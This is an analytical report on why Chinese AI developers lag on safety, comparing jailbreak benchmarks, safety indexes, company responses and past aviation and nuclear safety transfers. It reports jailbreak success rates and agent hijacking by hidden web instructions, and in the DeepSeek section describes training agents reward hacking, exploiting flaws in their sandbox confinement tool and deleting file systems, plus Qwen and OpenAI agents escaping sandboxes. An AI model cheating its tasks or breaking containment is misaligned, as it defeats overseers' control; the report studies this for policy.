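The controls could help safety a little by slowing releases. A laboratory that releases a major model once a year has more time to test it than one that does so every six months. But the small laboratories lose money and have to keep releasing models to raise funds, as Hindustan Times points out, so they may not spend the extra time on testing. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November 2026 and is late, partly because American companies have got better at stopping others from training on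 their models' answers. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, to fill the gap, The Business Times reported.

The new American rule also leaves room for testing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it requires a licence when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. An H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so a company could rent about 750 without reaching the threshold, although other export rules might still apply. Those chips could run all the jailbreak and agent tests estimated above in little more than a day.

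If Chinese developers still couldn't find the chips, outsiders could run the tests for them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers after the model's release, and a foreign institute could offer to do the same before a release. Developers could then no longer say they lacked the computing power for the tests, and no one would get more chips for training. A developer would have to trust the institute with an unreleased model, though, and a Chinese company might reasonably hesitate to hand one to an American agency.

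## Differences between firms with the same access to knowledge

Two firms that read the same papers and hire from the same universities should know roughly the same things. If one makes a much safer model, the difference probably comes from priorities or resources. Comparing such firms is one of the few ways to separate know-how from incentive without internal information from any company.

A simple model makes the logic clearer. Let a firm's level of safety be

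$$s = \min(k, e)$$

where $k$ is the best its know-how allows and $e$ is the level it is willing and able to pay for. If one firm reaches a high $s$, its $k$ must be at least that high. If a second firm has the same $k$ but a lower $s$, its $e$ must be lower. The argument breaks down if every firm does badly, because too little know-how and too little effort then look the same. It also breaks down if firms share the papers but not the experience, since $k$ may then differ between them after all.

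### Four Chinese models, tested in Chinese

The best comparison within China is *Who Judges the Judges?* (September 2026), in which Yang, Huang and colleagues put the same 9,415 queries to open-weight models from four Chinese companies. They wrote a question and a statement for each of 269 points in an internal safety policy, which gave 538 plain queries. They produced the other 8,877 by applying 21 kinds of attack, such as role-play and scrambled text. They ran the models without outside filters and with step-by-step reasoning turned off.

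Three AI models judged every answer, and a fourth decided the cases where they disagreed. Human experts checked between 20% and 80% of the answers, depending on how much the judges had disagreed.

| Share of answers | Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | MiniMax-M2.5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, all queries | 11.1% | 12.9% | 23.6% | 28.4% |
| Unsafe, plain queries | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
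| Unsafe, attacks | 11.7% | 13.7% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| Unsafe and of practical use | 4.2% | 5.9% | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Refusals | 53.1% | 51.3% | 11.9% | 31.7% |

All four models handled plain queries well and differed mainly under attack. This fits the claim that regulation sets priorities, since the filing tests use mostly plain questions and every company has to pass them. But it also fits a difference in skill, because plain queries are too easy to reveal one.

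The results for single attacks are more revealing. One old, widely shared role-playing jailbreak got unsafe answers from Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 59.6% of the time. The published totals imply an average of about 10% for the other three models. Three Chinese companies had therefore mostly dealt with this attack, and Moonshot could have found it with a web search. The most effective attack worked 91% of the time across the four models, but the comparison doesn't show whether the four companies lack the knowledge to stop it or haven't tried.

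Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also seem to fail in different ways. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely refused, and most of its safe answers dealt with a risky question carefully. Its developers may have preferred a model that answers rather than refuses. Kimi-K2.5 refused almost three times as often and still gave more unsafe answers, which looks more like the result of lightly tested safety training than a deliberate choice.

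The test is in Chinese, so English prompts can't explain these two companies' results. But the figures don't show whether DeepSeek's models are safer in Chinese than in English, because CAISI's 94% came from openly malicious requests under one effective jailbreak, while Yang and colleagues averaged results across 21 attacks, some of them weak.

Yang and colleagues use "unsafe" broadly. They counted a faithful translation of a French sentence calling smoking one of life's pleasures as unsafe because the model added no warning. Their seven categories include sexual content, terrorism, cults and risks to minors, but none specifically covers biological weapons or cyberattacks. The test therefore measures ordinary harmful content more than frontier risks. Most of the researchers work at a security company linked to iFlytek, which sells its own models, so they have no obvious reason to favour one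 of these four rivals over another.

Money doesn't explain the order. MiniMax is a loss-making start-up with thin margins and, like Moonshot, is small compared with Alibaba, yet its model did almost as well as Alibaba's. Inferential Gap found no safety results in MiniMax's recent launch documents, so the company may have done some safety work without publishing it, or its model may have learned to refuse by training on a Western model's answers. Release dates don't explain the order either. Qwen3.5 and the technical paper on Kimi-K2.5 both date from February 2026, but the two models are at opposite ends of the table.

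### Is it just the size of the model?

Model size is a more serious alternative explanation. The two larger models, Kimi-K2.5 (about a trillion parameters) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (about 670 billion), did much worse than the two smaller ones, Qwen3.5 (397 billion) and MiniMax-M2.5 (about 230 billion). With only four models to compare, size could explain the whole difference.

An older test helps because it covers several model sizes from the same company. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,128 harmful queries to 19 reasoning models and scored both the reasoning and the final answer. Models gained points for recognising the danger and steering towards something safe, and lost points for harmful or usable content. Overall scores run from 0 to 100, with higher scores being safer.

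| Parameters | Alibaba's Qwen3 | DeepSeek's R1 series |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 66.6 | 40.0 |
| 14 billion | 71.0 | 42.0 |
| 32 billion | 69.8 | 42.1 |
| Largest model (235 billion and 671 billion) | 54.0 | 51.4 |

At the same size, Alibaba's models lead DeepSeek's by 27 to 29 points, so model size can't be the only difference between the companies. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, which made its small models by training other companies' models on R1's output. It probably didn't think of them as products, though that was also a decision about priorities.

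The lead almost disappears among the largest models. Moonshot's reasoning model scored 58.4 and Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 scored 55.5, so Moonshot came first of the four companies, whereas it came last in the newer test. The scoring may partly explain this, because it rewards long, dense responses as well as safety. The models also differ between the tests, and a start-up can change a lot in a year.

Alibaba's best Qwen3 model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 76.4, which is 22 points more than its largest model. The four companies' largest models differ by only 7 points. Two models from one company, presumably built with access to the same knowledge, can therefore differ much more than two companies do, so one model per company is an unreliable measure of the company. Gao and colleagues think the largest models tend so strongly to help that they proceed even after identifying the risk. If that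 is right, making a large model safe takes extra work.

DeepSight, the Shanghai AI Laboratory toolkit, provides a third comparison. On text, Zhang and colleagues sort models into four groups, with the Qwen3 models and Anthropic's Claude in the top group, DeepSeek in the third, and Kimi in the last. That matches the September results, though the two teams share a senior researcher, Jing Shao, so they aren't fully independent. Google's Gemini-3-Flash was in the bottom group with Kimi. Google DeepMind has some of the world's best-known safety researchers, so having expertise somewhere in a company doesn't guarantee that every model benefits from it.

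Alibaba does better than DeepSeek in all three comparisons, so the difference between them is fairly secure for harmful content. Moonshot's ranking is much less consistent. These results do not carry over to frontier risks. On DeepSight's nine tests of risks such as deception, manipulation and hazardous knowledge, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best average of 14 models, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

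### Western firms with weak records

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) suggests that some American laboratories are far behind Anthropic and OpenAI on safety. If so, access to Western know-how is not enough to produce good safety practice. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies on this evidence, including Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Overall scores range from 0 (an F) to 4.0 (an A).

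| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

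The three Chinese companies average 0.74, while Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77. On this measure, the big divide is between three leading laboratories and everybody else, rather than between Chinese and non-Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already found a substantial gap between the same three leaders and a group made up of xAI, Meta and the three Chinese companies.

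xAI, Elon Musk's company, is the cleanest case. It can hire in California from the same pool of people as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has plenty of chips. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and one reviewer saw "gaping holes" in its dangerous-capability tests. Its framework contains thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about release. None of this looks like a shortage of available knowledge.

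Mistral is a less clear example. It is smaller and based in Paris, further from most of the experienced people, so limited resources may partly explain its result. But the index also describes its leaders as consistently playing down frontier risks and sometimes dismissing them. Wherever it is based, a company whose leaders hold this view has little reason to pay for dangerous-capability tests.

The rankings also changed quickly. Between the winter and summer editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, helped by a more detailed framework and more tests, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Companies don't normally lose safety expertise in seven months, although they can if the people who have it leave. Some of xAI's fall may be due to the index's new indicators on serious incidents and military use, or to xAI not returning the institute's survey this time.

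A bigger problem is that the index mostly grades what companies disclose. The institute admits that it can't easily distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Publishing a framework or a whistleblower policy takes willingness more than skill, so an index based on such disclosures will tend to make any low-scoring company look unwilling. The reviewers also had a summary of Chinese law, and the institute says the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect that law rather than their own leadership on safety.

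The "current harms" column is closer to measuring how the models behave, because it includes safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher on it than Meta and xAI. But the column also counts problems that are not evidence about jailbreaks. Meta lost marks over child safety on its products, and xAI lost marks over sexual images of real people, including minors.

### How much do open weights explain?

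Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral and the three Chinese companies all release open-weight models, and all four are in the bottom five. Perhaps the index and the safety tests are really measuring openness.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is the best check on whether openness explains the gap, since it is an open-weight model from a company with ample know-how. If CAISI's 2025 jailbreak figures for American models include gpt-oss, it was at most 7 points worse than the best closed model, while DeepSeek was at least 90 points worse. Openness would then explain less than a tenth of the gap. This estimate relies on one model and on the assumption that the figures include it, but it would have to be far too low for openness to be the main cause.

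Broader averages support this. Zhang and colleagues found safety rates of 72.6% for closed models and 71.6% for open ones on text. When the tests included images, the rates were 60.0% and 54.5%, so openness, or something that goes with it, may matter more there. Keeping the weights private doesn't guarantee safety. ByteDance's closed Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash accepted every harmless request in one DeepSight test but rejected only 36% of the harmful ones. xAI doesn't release the weights of its newest models either, and it scored below two of the Chinese companies that release theirs.

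And openness can't explain any of the differences in the September 2026 test, because all four models were open.

Openness could still affect incentives, despite the gpt-oss result. OpenAI earns its money from closed models and had a reputation to protect when it released gpt-oss, while a start-up whose business depends on giving models away gains less from the same safety work.

### Skill that stays inside the firm

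The remaining objection is that firms with the same access to knowledge can differ in experience. DeepSeek and Alibaba are both based in Hangzhou and can recruit the same graduates, but Alibaba has a safety team for its Qwen models and a separate corporate security team, while DeepSeek is a much smaller company. Alibaba's staff have probably learned things that DeepSeek's haven't. In the formula, DeepSeek may have a lower $k$ as well as a lower $e$.

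This is plausible, but two facts limit how much it can explain. MiniMax got close to Alibaba's result without a corporate security department of that size. And Alibaba gives some of its skill away. In October 2025 the Qwen team published a paper on Qwen3Guard, a filter model that anyone can download. Yang and colleagues tested it along with six other automated judges. On its stricter setting, it caught 60% of the unsafe answers to attacks and wrongly flagged 15% of the safe ones. If it did equally well on Kimi-K2.5's answers, the share of attacks that ended in an unsafe answer would fall from 30% to

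$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.60) = 0.12$$

which is about the rate Qwen3.5 achieves with no filter at all. Moonshot could have had this for its own service before it released Kimi-K2.5, at the price of some false alarms and some computing power. It may in fact run something similar, because the test covered only the bare model.

For ordinary harmful content and well-known jailbreaks, a Chinese company's poor results probably stem more from its priorities than from limits on what it could learn inside China. The evidence is moderately strong for DeepSeek, where several tests agree. It is weaker for Moonshot, whose ranking changes from test to test and which has since begun filtering its training data. The Western companies show that a lack of incentive is enough to produce a weak safety record even where know-how is plentiful, but they don't show that it caused the weak records in China.

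Comparing Chinese companies with each other is almost no help on dangerous-capability testing, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all got an F for risk assessment and no Chinese company in the index did well. xAI's D- suggests that neglect alone can lead to a grade nearly as low. But xAI could hire people who have run these tests before, and it isn't clear that a company in Hangzhou or Beijing could find many of them.

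## How Chinese developers responded when problems became public

A company that fixes a weakness soon after outsiders expose it probably could have fixed it earlier, while one that tries and fails probably lacks the skill. Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and DeepSeek all announced or described new safety measures between August and October 2026, when their models were under unusual scrutiny, so their responses offer a rough test of whether they lacked know-how or incentive.

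A quick fix is stronger evidence that a company already had the know-how when the skill takes longer to learn. A company that blocks a known jailbreak within a month may have learned how in that time, but producing good biological tests that quickly would require specialists it already had.

Making a problem public can also teach the developer some of what it didn't know, since a researcher who reports a jailbreak gives it an example to train against. If nothing improves, outsiders often can't tell whether the company tried to fix the problem.

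### Moonshot

In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard jailbroke two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and suggested further ideas, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard did not establish whether the advice would work. When the findings became public in September, Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard, and that it welcomed outside testing.

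On 24 October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model with filtered training data. The news site AsiaOne reported that Moonshot's stated aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is fairly loose because it lets Moonshot's models keep improving at hacking as long as someone else's are better.

The filtering, which made the model worse at hacking, also didn't address Mindgard's finding that Kimi's refusals on weapons and killing were easy to get around.

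On 9 November, researchers at FAR.AI reported that those refusals were still weak. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro answered only 0.3% of harmful requests made directly, but up to 99.4% under a simple attack. The attack worked in every area the researchers tested, including chemical and biological weapons.

This is the clearest case of a company announcing safety measures and a later test finding much the same weakness. It doesn't prove that Moonshot tried to fix its models' refusals and failed. Moonshot may have blocked Mindgard's jailbreak but not others, or its review may have come too late to affect the new model, which Moonshot launched only about a month after the bad press.

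Moonshot also had a good reason to put data filtering first, which protects downloaded copies of a model better than refusals do. But the filtering Moonshot described covered only cyber-related material, so it didn't make the model any safer on biology.

Moonshot's choice of cyber suggests that governments influenced it more than the press did. British and American testers had examined Kimi K3's hacking ability over the summer, and Beijing was preparing export controls on hacking tools. Washington had also threatened Moonshot directly. Lawfare reported that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* argued that a listing would deter American companies from using Kimi, and that Moonshot might lose enough business to change its practices.

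But Bessent and his colleagues were angry that Moonshot had allegedly trained on American models' answers. Better safeguards would not have settled that complaint, so the threat gave Moonshot only an indirect reason to work on them.

### Z.ai

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks of safety testing. No scandal involving its models had preceded the launch, but CAISI had reported in July that the previous model, GLM-5.2, answered sensitive biological questions too readily and never refused long tasks that involved building cyberattacks. Z.ai described new precautions against cyberattacks but none for biology.

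The most likely reason is the new model's hacking ability, which was nearly as good as that of American models, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai presented this as good news for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. The company also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

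Beijing may have had a hand in it too. In July, Reuters revealed that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think-tank. A company facing that prospect has a good reason to show that it can release a powerful model responsibly. All three companies took some step over the next four months: Z.ai delayed its weights, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max. (Alibaba had started withholding some weights in 2025, so the meeting can't explain all of its caution.)

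There is little evidence on whether Z.ai's extra safety training worked. After Z.ai released the weights, a user complained on Hugging Face, in a post titled *More refusals than 5.2*, that GLM-5.3 refused too much and that its refusals used "exactly the same language and reasoning" as those of Anthropic's Claude. One complaint is weak evidence, but if the user is right, Z.ai may have made the model more cautious partly by training it on Claude's answers, which Anthropic did not intend. In that case, the quick improvement would be little evidence of what Z.ai's own staff knew.

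Waiting two weeks to publish the weights required almost no technical skill, so the staged release shows that Z.ai's priorities had changed, at least for this model. That same summer, Z.ai let customers run a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under a false name before its official launch.

### ByteDance

In an internal email reported by Chinese media on 13 October 2026, ByteDance's Seed unit told staff it was setting up a department called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The department is separate from the data and safety department that TechNode had reported in August.

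Seed made the change mainly for commercial reasons. Its staff had concluded that, besides preventing risks, safety would determine whether companies could use models on a large scale, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Chinese developers had mostly left this work to their compliance departments. The new department will write rules for how models should behave, build tests and protections, train models for safety, and monitor risks. Seed also plans to seek independent checks of its work through universities and other institutions, according to The News International.

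ByteDance made the announcement three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, when both countries were paying more attention to agents. The announcement did not follow a public failure of a ByteDance model, and the company may have been responding to a competitor's accident. It also seems to have borrowed a little from OpenAI's way of organising the work, since "Preparedness" is OpenAI's name for its own work on severe risks.

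The case offers some evidence about incentives even without test results. ByteDance already had some of the people it needed in its Responsible AI team, which it moved into the department. The move changed their position in the company, and Seed promised them computing power. But ByteDance still has to hire for the new work, and nobody can judge the result until the department has taken a model through to release.

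### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's most detailed safety work of 2026 concerns reward hacking by the agents it trains in sandboxes. DeepSeek writes in its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that agents often tried to cheat or accidentally crashed the sandbox. Some exploited recently disclosed software flaws, including one in a security tool that DeepSeek uses to confine them. Others found leaked answers through software package services or deleted the whole file system.

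In response, DeepSeek gave each sandbox its own permissions and tightened the rules on network access. If an agent crashes its sandbox, the training system now counts the attempt as a failure. DeepSeek also checks coding tasks before using them. Several agents attempt each task, another looks for ways to cheat on it, and a repair agent fixes any problems before the task is checked again.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the platform that runs all this in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*. One unit of it runs about 3 million sandboxes a day. Its designers assumed that agents can't be trusted, so they cut the sandboxes off from the training servers except through one controlled channel. The platform is a large piece of engineering, with more than 100 authors on the paper, but most of it exists to run agents quickly and cheaply rather than to restrain them.

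DeepSeek had its own reasons to do this, because cheating and crashes spoil its training. It may also have learned from OpenAI's accident in July. As Colville notes, OpenAI's agents first got out through an internal package manager with internet access, which is close to one of the routes DeepSeek's agents used. But DeepSeek says containing its agents became one of its main engineering problems as V4.1's training grew to millions of simultaneous sandboxes, which would have been reason enough even without OpenAI's accident.

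The new rules protect DeepSeek's own computers but don't come with the model people download. DeepSeek advises those users to limit an agent's permissions, isolate complex tasks and have a person approve important actions, according to Mint. The rules might still improve the released model indirectly, because a model that is never rewarded for cheating in training is less likely to learn to cheat. Fangcun's finding that V4.1 Flash behaved better than earlier V4 models is consistent with this. DeepSeek says it used no new training algorithms and put nearly all its effort into better tasks and environments, so any improvement probably came from methods it already had. But in its account of the countermeasures, DeepSeek doesn't say how often its models cheated before or after them.

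DeepSeek acted faster on reward hacking, which disrupted its own training, than on jailbreaks, which mostly endangered other people. It had a set of countermeasures against reward hacking in place within five months of releasing V4. The jailbreak problem was public by January 2025, yet 16 months later V4 Pro still complied with almost every request when attacked. The comparison is not quite fair, because resisting every jailbreak is harder than securing a sandbox, and no developer has managed it. But DeepSeek could have blocked the old public jailbreak that still worked on V4 Pro.

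Alibaba is a better example of a company that tried and fell short. Its Qwen team published research on reward hacking in June 2026, yet Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox in Alibaba's own test that September. This looks like a lack of know-how, but American developers haven't solved the problem either.

### What happened after each exposure?

These four responses are a biased sample. Concordia AI's newsletter reported them all, in three issues between 10 September and 29 October 2026, because in each case a company had done something new. It would have had no such reason to report on a company that ignored a bad test result.

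A fairer approach is to start with the exposures and look at the company's next tested model.

| What became public | Later model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 gave in to all 50 jailbreak prompts | DeepSeek's R1-0528 | Answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| September 2025: that 94% result | DeepSeek's V4 Pro | Answered 98–100% under three kinds of attack |
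| November 2025: Chinese coding models, including DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, often wrote attack code | DeepSeek's V4 Pro | Gave in under attack, including on cyberattacks |
| The same November 2025 results | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even when jailbroken |
| September 2026: two Kimi models discussed weapons and assassinations when jailbroken | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Answered up to 99.4% under attack |

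Only one of the four later models, GLM-5.2, did clearly better on the weakness that had been reported. The tests differ, so the higher rates don't show that any company got worse. The list is also incomplete, and evaluators probably choose models they expect to do badly. Still, it reflects less well on the companies than the announcements do, and bad publicity alone has rarely been followed by a fix that testing confirmed.

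That could mean that the companies lacked skill or that bad publicity gave them too little incentive. The second explanation seems more likely for DeepSeek, given how quickly it dealt with reward hacking. One month of public pressure is too short to tell which explanation fits Moonshot.

### Were they improving anyway?

Some improvement would have come without any exposure. Concordia found that safeguards against misuse had already improved across the models it tested in the first quarter of 2026, before the summer's incidents. A model also tends to make headlines when it does unusually badly, so the company's next model is likely to look better even if the company changes nothing. Comparing a company's progress after an exposure with that of similar companies that escaped attention would account for both effects, but evaluators have rarely run the same tests on the same companies often enough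 to make that comparison.

Pressure can also lead developers to act without a scandal about a particular model, as may have happened with agent hijacking. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an agent program, spread rapidly in China. A government vulnerability database warned about it on 5 February, and 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety at about the same time. In mid-March the national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then issued its own guidance, which became a popular topic on social media, AI Safety in China reported.

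GLM-5.2 came out three months later and resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried. Z.ai may have been responding to these warnings, to business customers with the same worry, or both. Without results for an earlier GLM model under the same attacks, we can't be sure that GLM-5.2 was an improvement. But GLM-5.2 was strong on agent hijacking, which officials had spent the spring warning about, and weak on biological weapons, which they had said much less about.

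## What nuclear and aviation safety transfers to China show

In the early 1990s Chinese airlines were among the most dangerous in the world. By 2007 their safety record was among the best, and American companies and officials had given them a great deal of help. Foreigners also taught China much of what it first knew about running nuclear power stations and guarding nuclear material. These cases help show whether safety know-how from abroad made a difference in China, and whether it did so even when recipients had little incentive to use it.

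### Airlines

China's airlines grew faster than their ability to fly safely. Traffic had risen by an average of 22% a year for 12 years, according to China Economic Review's *Raising standards*, and by 1994 the country had 40 airlines. The Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* reported that in March 1993 the state press blamed a series of crashes on slack controls and on airlines that let pilots fly overtime to keep up with demand.

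The worst crash came in June 1994, when a China Northwest Airlines plane went down minutes after leaving Xi'an, killing all 160 people aboard. The authorities first blamed an engine explosion, then charged five mechanics with wrongly connecting part of the autopilot (Pasztor, 2007, *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record*).

The crashes happened even though the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been teaching Chinese officials for more than a decade. It gave a delegation a five-week course in 1982, signed a cooperation agreement in 1986 and opened a Beijing office in December 1993, according to Kraus (2010), in *Celebrating a History of Excellence*. China had also reorganised its regulator, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC), on the FAA's model.

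About a week after the Xi'an crash, Boeing began offering free safety courses to hundreds of Chinese controllers and airline staff, and free flight simulator time to pilots. The plane that crashed was a Russian Tupolev, but Boeing's executives worried that more accidents in China would hurt their sales. Boeing and later the FAA also helped China rewrite its aviation rules. Chet Ekstrand, who worked on the rules for Boeing, told Pasztor that his team gave Chinese officials time to weigh the alternatives and reach their own conclusions, and never simply handed over a plan.

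The Chinese authorities also changed their behaviour in the same years. The CAAC announced a safety crackdown in July 1994. At crucial points, its officials threatened to halt deliveries of new aircraft until they were confident that the airlines took a multi-year safety plan seriously. They also knew that the FAA was stepping up its checks on foreign carriers and could restrict Chinese flights to the United States.

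After two more disasters in spring 2002, the Communist leadership put an airline pilot, Yang Yuanyuan, in charge of the CAAC and told him to meet world standards or expect another shake-up. Yang temporarily banned domestic flights after midnight, restricted the creation of new airlines and warned that he would force unsafe airlines out of the market. The CAAC required new pilots to gain more experience before carrying passengers. Chinese airlines also began monitoring recorded flight data, which can reveal a pilot's mistakes before they cause an accident.

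| Period | Record of Chinese airlines |
|---|---|
| Two years to July 1994 | Seven crashes, more than 500 deaths |
| The next three years | One accident, 35 deaths |
| Spring 2002 | Two crashes, 241 deaths |
| November 2004 to October 2007 | No jetliner crashes in more than 8.5 million flying hours |

The first two rows come from Lewis, a journalist who reported from Beijing for Flight International, and the other two from Pasztor. Boeing calculated in 2007 that the accident rate had improved roughly tenfold since the mid-1990s. The improvement lasted, and the crash of a Boeing 737-800 in March 2022 was the first major accident for a Chinese airline in almost a decade, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute.

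The sudden fall after July 1994 is unlikely to have been luck. If crashes had continued at seven every two years, there would have been about 10.5 in the next three. The chance of having no more than one would then be

$$P = e^{-10.5}(1 + 10.5) \approx 0.0003$$

Governments tend to announce crackdowns after unusually bad spells, so the true rate was probably lower than seven in two years. But even at half that rate, the chance is only about 3%, and traffic was still growing.

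The Marron Institute at New York University dates the turnaround later than Lewis does. It says crash rates stayed high in the late 1990s despite foreign advice and fell after 2002, when the government made the new regulator answerable for results. Lewis was writing in 1997, so he may have seen the first good years of an improvement that later stalled. The 2002 disasters don't settle which account is right, because officials blamed one of them on arson by a passenger.

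Both accounts date the improvement to when the government began to insist on safety. Boeing stepped up its help in the same summer as the 1994 crackdown, so we can't fully separate their effects. But training thousands of pilots and mechanics takes years, while an airline can stop flying exhausted crews within weeks, so enforcement probably explains more of the early improvement.

The best-known channel for American help, the US–China Aviation Cooperation Program, started too late to explain most of the improvement. The FAA, a US trade agency and ten American companies, including Boeing and General Electric, launched it in April 2004. By Kraus's figures, the trade agency's first three grants totalled only about $3.5 million. The money paid for technical advice and for management courses, one of which included 12 weeks in the United States. The programme probably did more to maintain standards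 as the industry kept growing than to raise them.

The writer James Fallows tells much of this story in his book *China Airborne*. In Asia Society's *James Fallows on China's 'Safety Revolution'* (2012), he too credits Western collaboration with raising Chinese standards.

Punishment alone had not been enough to prevent serious accidents. According to The Independent's *Out of China*, the authorities punished 120 people for flying accidents in the year before a new CAAC head promised to end serious ones. The Xi'an crash came shortly after that promise. Punishment can also make flying less safe, because people who fear it hide their mistakes. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes the ChinAI newsletter, told Schmidt Sciences, which funds his research, that this fear was one of the main obstacles to safer flying in China. American regulators protect people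 who report errors, whereas China increased the punishment for failing to report them and ended up with similarly thorough reporting.

### Nuclear power

China's first large commercial nuclear plant, at Daya Bay in Guangdong, started up in the early 1990s with reactors from the French company Framatome. The French state utility EDF helped manage construction and train the Chinese operators. A Hong Kong power company owned a quarter of the plant.

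The plant's owners had strong reasons to run it safely. The Chernobyl disaster happened in 1986, while the project was still being negotiated, and about a million people in Hong Kong, the plant's main market, signed a petition against building a reactor so close to them.

Chernobyl also led nuclear operators to form the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants. Ding thinks such associations are effective because one company's accident damages the reputation of the whole industry, so the best operators have a reason to help the worst. The associations keep their findings private among members, which makes a badly run plant more willing to compare its record with others'.

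China created a nuclear safety regulator in 1984, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission worked with it for years. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, credits this collaboration with helping China develop a modern regulatory system (*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the regulator in 2010 and 2016. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Chinese government stopped approving new plants for well over a year and inspected its existing ones.

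It is harder to say how much safer all this made China's reactors. A Chinese government white paper posted by the USC U.S.-China Institute claims "a good safety record", and China has had no publicly known reactor disaster. But such disasters are so rare anywhere that three decades without one is only modest evidence of good practice. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that officials have favoured expansion over safety and that regulators can't keep up. Aviation is the more convincing success because small aviation accidents are common enough to give a measurable rate.

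### Nuclear security and the laboratories

Nuclear security means keeping weapons and nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists. In 1994, Hecker first visited the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian research centre in Beijing, and found its safety and security practices "lax or non-existent".

American laboratories had already begun to help through exchanges on measuring and tracking nuclear material, which started in 1984. Over the next ten years, five Chinese scientists made long visits to American laboratories. Hecker says these scientists laid the foundation of China's system for controlling its nuclear material, starting with the country's first two nuclear power plants.

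In July 1994 the State Department approved exchanges that would also include China's nuclear weapons laboratories. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, but Washington limited the programme mostly to nuclear security and preventing the spread of weapons. The programme's high point was a week in Beijing in June 1998, when scientists showed Chinese officials and industry how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material.

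The programme collapsed the next year. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen the designs of advanced American warheads. An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that espionage had probably sped up Chinese weapons work, but thought China had more likely used the information to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also thought contacts between the laboratories could benefit safety. Washington discouraged those contacts anyway, and Beijing cut them off.

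By 2004 the Chinese weapons scientists were willing to resume the exchange. They asked for a letter from Washington saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The official in charge of the American weapons laboratories could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", so the exchange never restarted.

Cooperation with China's civilian institutes did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. In 2011 they agreed to set up a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing. It opened in March 2016, and Hecker describes it as one of the most modern training centres of its kind. Official cooperation has since broken down again. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a non-profit, says strategic competition derailed it, though experts from both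 countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

Hecker is confident that security at civilian sites improved a great deal, but he is less clear about the weapons sites. In one passage he says the Americans don't know how much of the new practice those sites adopted, because they lost contact. In another he says he believes security improved at all Chinese nuclear sites, since the weapons laboratories could learn from the civilian institute. Outsiders can't check the second claim, and Hecker has a reason to think well of these exchanges because he spent much of his career on them.

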